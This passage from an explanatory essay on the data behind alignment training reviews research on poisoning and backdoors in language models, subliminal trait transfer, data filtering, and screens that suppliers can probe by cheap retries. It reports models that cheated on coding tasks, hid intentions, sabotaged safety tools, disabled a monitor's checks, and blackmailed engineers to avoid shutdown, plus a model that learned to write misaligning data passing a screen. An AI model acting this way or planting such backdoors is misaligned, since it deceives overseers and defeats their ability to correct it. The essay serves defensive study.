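4. Making a defense strong enough to last will make it unacceptable to people. This is borne out for model outputs and only partly for pictures. The one setting of antidistillation sampling whose damage survived reinforcement learning also ruined the teacher's answers. Convolution-based noise stopped working when researchers held it to the customary limit on visible change. FUSE has done better within that limit, but only against countermeasures that its makers chose.

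5. Businesses will sell the removal of protections, as solving services sell CAPTCHA answers. This is untested. Resellers of access to Claude show that such intermediaries appear when customers want something enough, but there seems to be no public record of a company that sells cleaned pictures. General image models may have removed the need for one.

### Protection as friction

These predictions all concern whether someone can defeat a protection. CAPTCHAs remained useful long after researchers had defeated them, because every attempt still cost the attacker something. Motoyama and colleagues called this friction. They also wrote that CAPTCHAs, like most such defenses, become less efficient over time.

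Phone verification is a current example. Many sites send a code to a new user's phone, and SIM farms use racks of phone cards to receive these codes in bulk and sell them. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of the daily price of fake verifications on more than 500 platforms. Min (2025) reported prices as low as 8 cents in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds*.

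Even that lowest price is 80 times the tenth of a cent that a CAPTCHA answer cost in 2010. At the old estimate of $0.00001 earned per spam message, an account would have to send

$0.08 ÷ $0.00001 = 8,000 messages

to pay for its verification, compared with 100 for the CAPTCHA. The figures come from different markets and are more than a decade apart, so the result is only rough. But sellers beat phone checks every day, and the checks still rule out any scheme that earns less than a few cents per account.

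*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might occasionally get an attacker into that customer's bank account. But finding out the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the accounts it opened are worth, so nobody does it on a large scale.

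By the same logic, a perturbation might protect a picture if the picture adds so little to a model that even $0.006 is too much to pay for cleaning it. A company that can detect protected pictures cheaply would then do better to leave them out, as Nightshade's makers hope. But a company with ten million such pictures can spread the cost of a cleaner over all of them, so the argument is stronger for owners who use an uncommon tool.

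Perturbations would slow trainers for longer if each new model required the extra work again. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports that preprocessing that takes little compute often fails against complex perturbations, while methods that change the training itself need massive computation and can lower accuracy on clean data. A company using those methods would have to repeat that computation for each new model, much as a spammer pays for each CAPTCHA. But if a cleaner worked well enough, the company could run it once and reuse the cleaned pictures.

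Small trainers may be the ones who give up. Someone who wants to imitate one artist can use a free published method instead of a $50,000 purifier, but getting it to work may take an evening. If the evening is worth $50 (an invented figure) and the artist has 18 pictures online, that comes to about $2.80 per picture. A hobbyist with only a mild interest in the artist may decide against it. However, some trainers will get past much of the protection without countermeasures, as Hönig and colleagues did with Glaze.

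Trainers who mix protected and clean pictures may also gain a little from the protected ones. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026), which introduced FUSE, reports that earlier methods protected less well when only some of the pictures carried noise. With FUSE, the results of training on the mix were usually closest to those from the clean pictures alone, so the model gained almost nothing from the protected ones.

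No study seems to have measured how often imitators abandon a protected artist. Many who do probably switch to an artist whose pictures are unprotected. That helps the artist who used the tool, but the benefit depends on other artists not using it. If most artists protected their work, a hobbyist would have fewer easy alternatives and more reason to spend an evening getting around the protection.

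## What follows for the data that alignment training relies on

In alignment training, the developer wants the model to learn from the data, but someone else may have altered the data beforehand. After the data arrives, the developer can still choose how to clean it, how to train on it and how to test the model. The same advantage defeats most protections on published pictures, and it also works against alterations that make the model visibly worse. Against an alteration that teaches the model one hidden behavior, it helps only a developer who knows what to look for.

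### Five kinds of data and who could alter them

A language model first trains on an enormous amount of web text, which developers filter beforehand. Alignment training in the narrow sense comes later and has to work with whatever the first stage left in the model. Anyone who can edit a web page can alter the text used in that first stage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining collection. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a movement that hopes to make ChatGPT and Gemini useless in this way. The developer moves last, choosing a filter after the altered page is already online.

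Written examples pair a request with a good answer. Developers often get them from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could become one of those contractors, though researchers have studied this route less. Here too, the developer acts after the attacker, and can check who wrote each example.

To make a preference judgment, a person compares two answers and marks the better one. Training then makes answers like the one marked more likely. A dishonest judge can mark the worse answer, and researchers have created backdoors by planting false judgments. The developer can respond by having several people judge the same pair.

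In reinforcement learning, the developer sets tasks that a program can score, such as repairing code until it passes a set of checks. The model then attempts the tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, including cheating. This can happen without an outsider altering the data. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* covers a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks from Claude's development. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, then began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do. The developer can fix the scoring once somebody notices the cheating, much as an operator replaces a CAPTCHA that bots have learned to solve.

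Models also write training data, such as sample conversations and corrected answers, and they increasingly help design the training. In a study by Anthropic, AI agents worked out how to train a model out of ten common failures, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Their best method outperformed experienced researchers' ideas. Whoever controls the writing model or its instructions can alter the data it writes, and a flaw in the model can alter that data unintentionally. The developer moves last unless the writing model can see which texts the developer rejects and try again.

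### Damage that shows up in tests

Suppose a firm that sells written examples alters them so that a rival's model learns little from them. The rival can train one copy of its model with the examples and another without, then compare the two on held-out questions. If both score the same, the rival can clean the examples, throw them out or ask for its money back. Cleaning often works, as it did for most unlearnable images, and later reinforcement learning may undo some of the damage, as it did with antidistillation sampling.

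The comparison fails if the developer has no test for what the examples were supposed to teach. Say 500 examples show a model how to answer somebody who plans to cheat an elderly relative out of a house. If the developer's test has 10,000 questions and 20 of them concern fraud within families, a model that gets all 20 wrong loses only

20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2%

of the overall score. Good conduct covers a great many such cases, so a developer needs finer tests for it than for a picture classifier with ten classes.

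Data planted to create a backdoor doesn't show up in the comparison, because both copies get the same score unless the trigger appears.

### How many planted documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. By that measure, large models looked safe because an attacker would have to plant so many documents. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents as long as the ones they planted.

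To find out whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters, the team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size. The team hid 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data and repeated every combination three times. The documents taught the model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The team measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is low for ordinary prose and high for nonsense, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

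The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The effect was about the same even though the share differed by a factor of more than 20.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They planted examples that taught Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, so a developer can't count on clean data to weaken a backdoor. Clean pictures of the same subject do, however, weaken the protection on photographs.

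Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish because gibberish is easy to measure, and they didn't check whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it planted. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer, using clean written examples, preference judgments and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when it met a trigger.

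The table gives the share of test prompts containing the trigger for which the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. The rate is lower on a single attempt, but an agent in use would get many attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger made of ordinary text | Trigger made of rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
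| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The later training hardly weakened the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger, the rate was 92.0% after the written examples, 91.3% after the preference judgments and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues think that larger models are better at retaining a rare association, and they worry that the trend will continue. They tested only up to 4 billion parameters, so extending the trend to the much larger models that companies sell is an extrapolation.

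Their main experiments used about 100 million tokens of planted text, far more than the 250 documents contained. At the lowest rate they tried, one token in 200,000, the planted text came to about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 250 documents. The largest model still produced the command on some prompts.

Ordinary tests didn't reveal the poisoning. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. On a standard set of command-line requests without the trigger, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command. The better trigger was also text that might occur naturally on a user's computer, so searching the training data for strange strings wouldn't have found that trigger.

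Souly and colleagues argue that publishing such results helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to commit to the planted documents first and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Hu's team had the advantages of moving last but no reason to suspect a particular trigger, and three stages of clean training weren't enough to remove the trigger's effect.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

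In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
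3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without telling it about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also saw it in Qwen2.5, a smaller open-weight model. A person reading the lists would see only numbers. In alignment training, the teacher might be an assistant with a slight tendency to deceive, and the data might be its answers to arithmetic problems.

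Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. Like Cloud, they fine-tuned their open-weight students with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect faded when that set was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions that came before each question. In one experiment, a student named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in training and 12.9% of the time without them.

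On this evidence, a developer who fine-tunes all of a model's parameters faces less risk. But OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation covers the GPT models. Other results suggest greater risk. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, but it can cross between different models if the questions cover a broad range of subjects. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a version that worked with all the models they used and survived all 11 data-cleaning defenses they tried, including one that had another model paraphrase every example.

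A trait may pass to a student model mainly through a few tokens in each text. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares how likely each token is under a biased teacher and under a neutral one. Five tokens per example accounted for 71% of the total difference when the teacher was biased toward malicious answers, and 67% when it preferred owls. A developer could leave those tokens out of training, which earlier work found weakens the trait's transfer. But finding them this way requires a biased teacher for comparison, so the developer must already know which trait to suspect.

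In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found another difficulty for developers checking their data. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on all the lists answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on 20 times as many of Michael's lists, without the other users' lists, produced at most 4.0% German answers.

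Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In Michael's lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can attach the German tendency to either. It mostly attaches the tendency to the task, so the tendency doesn't appear in conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the tendency, so only the name can account for it.

Clarke and colleagues also tested a method that developers use to make training safer. When some training examples show a model cheating, the developer adds an instruction that asks for cheating, so that the model connects the behavior with the instruction and behaves well without it. The team trained models on 970 examples, varying the share that showed cheating under such an instruction. The rest showed normal answers under a normal instruction. When all the examples showed cheating, 6.7% of the model's answers to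 unrelated questions were misaligned under the cheating instruction, about the same as for an untrained model. When 20% did, the rate was 15.7%. The rate didn't rise under the normal instruction, so the developer's ordinary tests would have missed the change.

These language models also used LoRA, so Nief's criticism may apply to some of the results. But the same effect appeared in a small handwritten-digit classifier whose parameters were all trained. Adding correctly labeled pictures raised the rate at which a planted mark misled that classifier from 9.8% to 60.5%.

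A developer who tests each batch of data separately can therefore approve a batch that becomes harmful in a mixture. Testing every possible mixture is impractical, since 20 batches can be combined in more than a million ways. It makes more sense to test the mixture the developer plans to use and to repeat the test whenever that mixture changes.

### Leaving text out of training

A developer that releases an open-weight model is also in the photographer's position. Other people can continue training it, and the developer can't recall the copies, so a safeguard in the model has to withstand whatever they do later.

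O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a safeguard of this kind in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a model that lacked certain biological knowledge, and used harmless facts as a stand-in for information that could help somebody make a weapon. Their filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A second version used a small classifier to restore some of the documents removed from the last part of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models did as well on general tests as one trained on unfiltered data.

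The team then trained the filtered models on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens of text. The models remained substantially resistant throughout. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps, because they hide knowledge that the model still has. A filtered model has to learn that knowledge from the beginning.

The researchers also compared withholding text with corrupting it, which is closer to what an owner does by perturbing data. They had another AI model rewrite the biological documents with errors, subtly in one version and drastically in the other, and mixed the results into the later part of training. Adding the corrupted text gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling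 biology helped the models guess on multiple-choice questions. Whatever the reason, the corrupted text still contained some information about its subject, and a perturbed picture has the same weakness.

Withheld text, like the hidden reasoning of commercial models, leaves nothing to clean. Anyone who wants to train on it has to get the material elsewhere, and the safeguard is worth roughly what that costs. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, which is cheap, so the researchers expect good data to be the bottleneck. The collection and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, but that was for one research project. A determined group might need much less, or might find the documents already assembled.

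Filtering also fails if a user supplies the missing text. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. A second safeguard, applied after pretraining, helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood both extra training and a passage in the prompt. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the same problem for models that can search the web.

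For alignment, the more important limit is that filtering may not remove bad tendencies. Other teams have filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, and their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can show without any special knowledge. If they are right, developers can't make a model honest by withholding data.

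Filters have improved since. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing single tokens instead of whole documents kept more useful knowledge for the same reduction in dangerous knowledge. The method also worked better as models grew. The researchers warn that this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

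### Data screens as tests

A developer's data screen is much like a CAPTCHA. It should pass honest data and stop harmful data without a person reading every item. The developer corresponds to the CAPTCHA's operator, and whoever supplies the data corresponds to the solver.

Cheap retries weaken a screen as they weaken a CAPTCHA. If it misses 1% of harmful texts, someone who submits 100 different ones has a good chance of getting at least one through:

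1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This assumes that the supplier learns nothing from earlier rounds. A supplier who sees which texts pass can write more like them, so the chance of passing rises with every round.

A screen usually doesn't make fresh random choices as a CAPTCHA does, because it should give the same text the same result every time. O'Brien and colleagues published their filter's code so that others could use and check it, as good research practice requires. Anyone can therefore test a text privately with the same code, as often as they like, before posting it.

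How much a supplier can learn about a developer's screen depends on where the data comes from. Someone who edits a web page usually never finds out whether a particular company kept the edited version. A contractor may find out from rejected work. A model that writes training data gets the clearest signal if the developer rewards it for texts that pass the screen, because training then automatically does the CAPTCHA solver's work of finding what passes. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that a Claude model with repeated access to a screen like Anthropic's own eventually wrote data that passed it and still made a small research model misaligned.

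Unlike a CAPTCHA operator, who can't test last year's visitors again, a developer who has kept the data can run a better screen over all of it and train a new model without the rejected items. The old model keeps what it learned, though, and customers may be using it in the meantime.

### Records, limits on tries and tests of the finished model

A provenance record lists where each item of data came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. It can include a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Developers need such records because poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run malicious programs, as Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft warn in *Trained to betray*. If a developer discovers that one contractor was dishonest, the record shows which examples to remove.

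A record can show that nobody has changed a file since it arrived, but not that its author was honest. A malicious edit to an encyclopedia page still has an accurate record. Records are more useful for written examples and judgments, where the developer knows the people involved, than for web pages by millions of strangers. They could also help with text written by models. Traits pass most consistently between related models, so the developer would want to know which model wrote each item and what instructions it had. Clarke's results suggest recording the mixture as well.

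Limiting repeated tries is the data equivalent of blocking an address after several failed CAPTCHAs. A developer can cap how much each person submits, keep the screen secret, and drop rejected items without telling anyone, as Cloudflare's maze leaves crawlers unsure whether it has caught them. The cap is only as strong as the check on identity. Suppose a website that collects examples from the public allows 100 submissions per account. At 8 cents, the lowest price for a fake phone verification in the previous section, 10,000 tries cost

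10,000 ÷ 100 × $0.08 = $8

It is harder for one person to pose as several contractors when each has to show a passport. Keeping rejections secret also stops honest contractors from correcting their mistakes. When models write the data, the simplest way to limit what they learn about the screen is to keep its results out of their training, which the developer fully controls.

The last option is to test the trained model instead of its data, as Draganov and colleagues recommend. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 was the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training. The assessment revealed several problems, including models that would blackmail engineers in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. Finding this behavior did not require knowing which data had caused it. Such tests also cover cheating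 learned in reinforcement learning and the effects of mixing data, which checks on separate items can miss.

Behavioral tests work best on behavior that a model shows readily. Audits by Anthropic exposed open sabotage, such as a model switching off all of a crashing safety monitor's checks when it was supposed to repair the monitor. The researchers say their main limitation is that they didn't study subtler sabotage, such as a model deliberately working a little below its ability. Even an excellent test can reveal a backdoor only if it includes the trigger. If the trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a billion (an invented figure), a developer who tries a million ordinary prompts has about one chance in a thousand of finding it.

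Looking inside the model might avoid the need to find the trigger, but recent evidence is discouraging. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction. A direction based on general questions from earlier Anthropic research on hidden backdoors did no better than random ones. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but somebody who has downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the team tried only this family of methods.

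Developers can keep their tests useful for longer than a CAPTCHA. A model trained on a test's results can learn to pass the test without changing in the way the developer hoped, so developers have to keep some tests out of training. When one of these tests does influence training, the developer can write another and run it on every model still in use.
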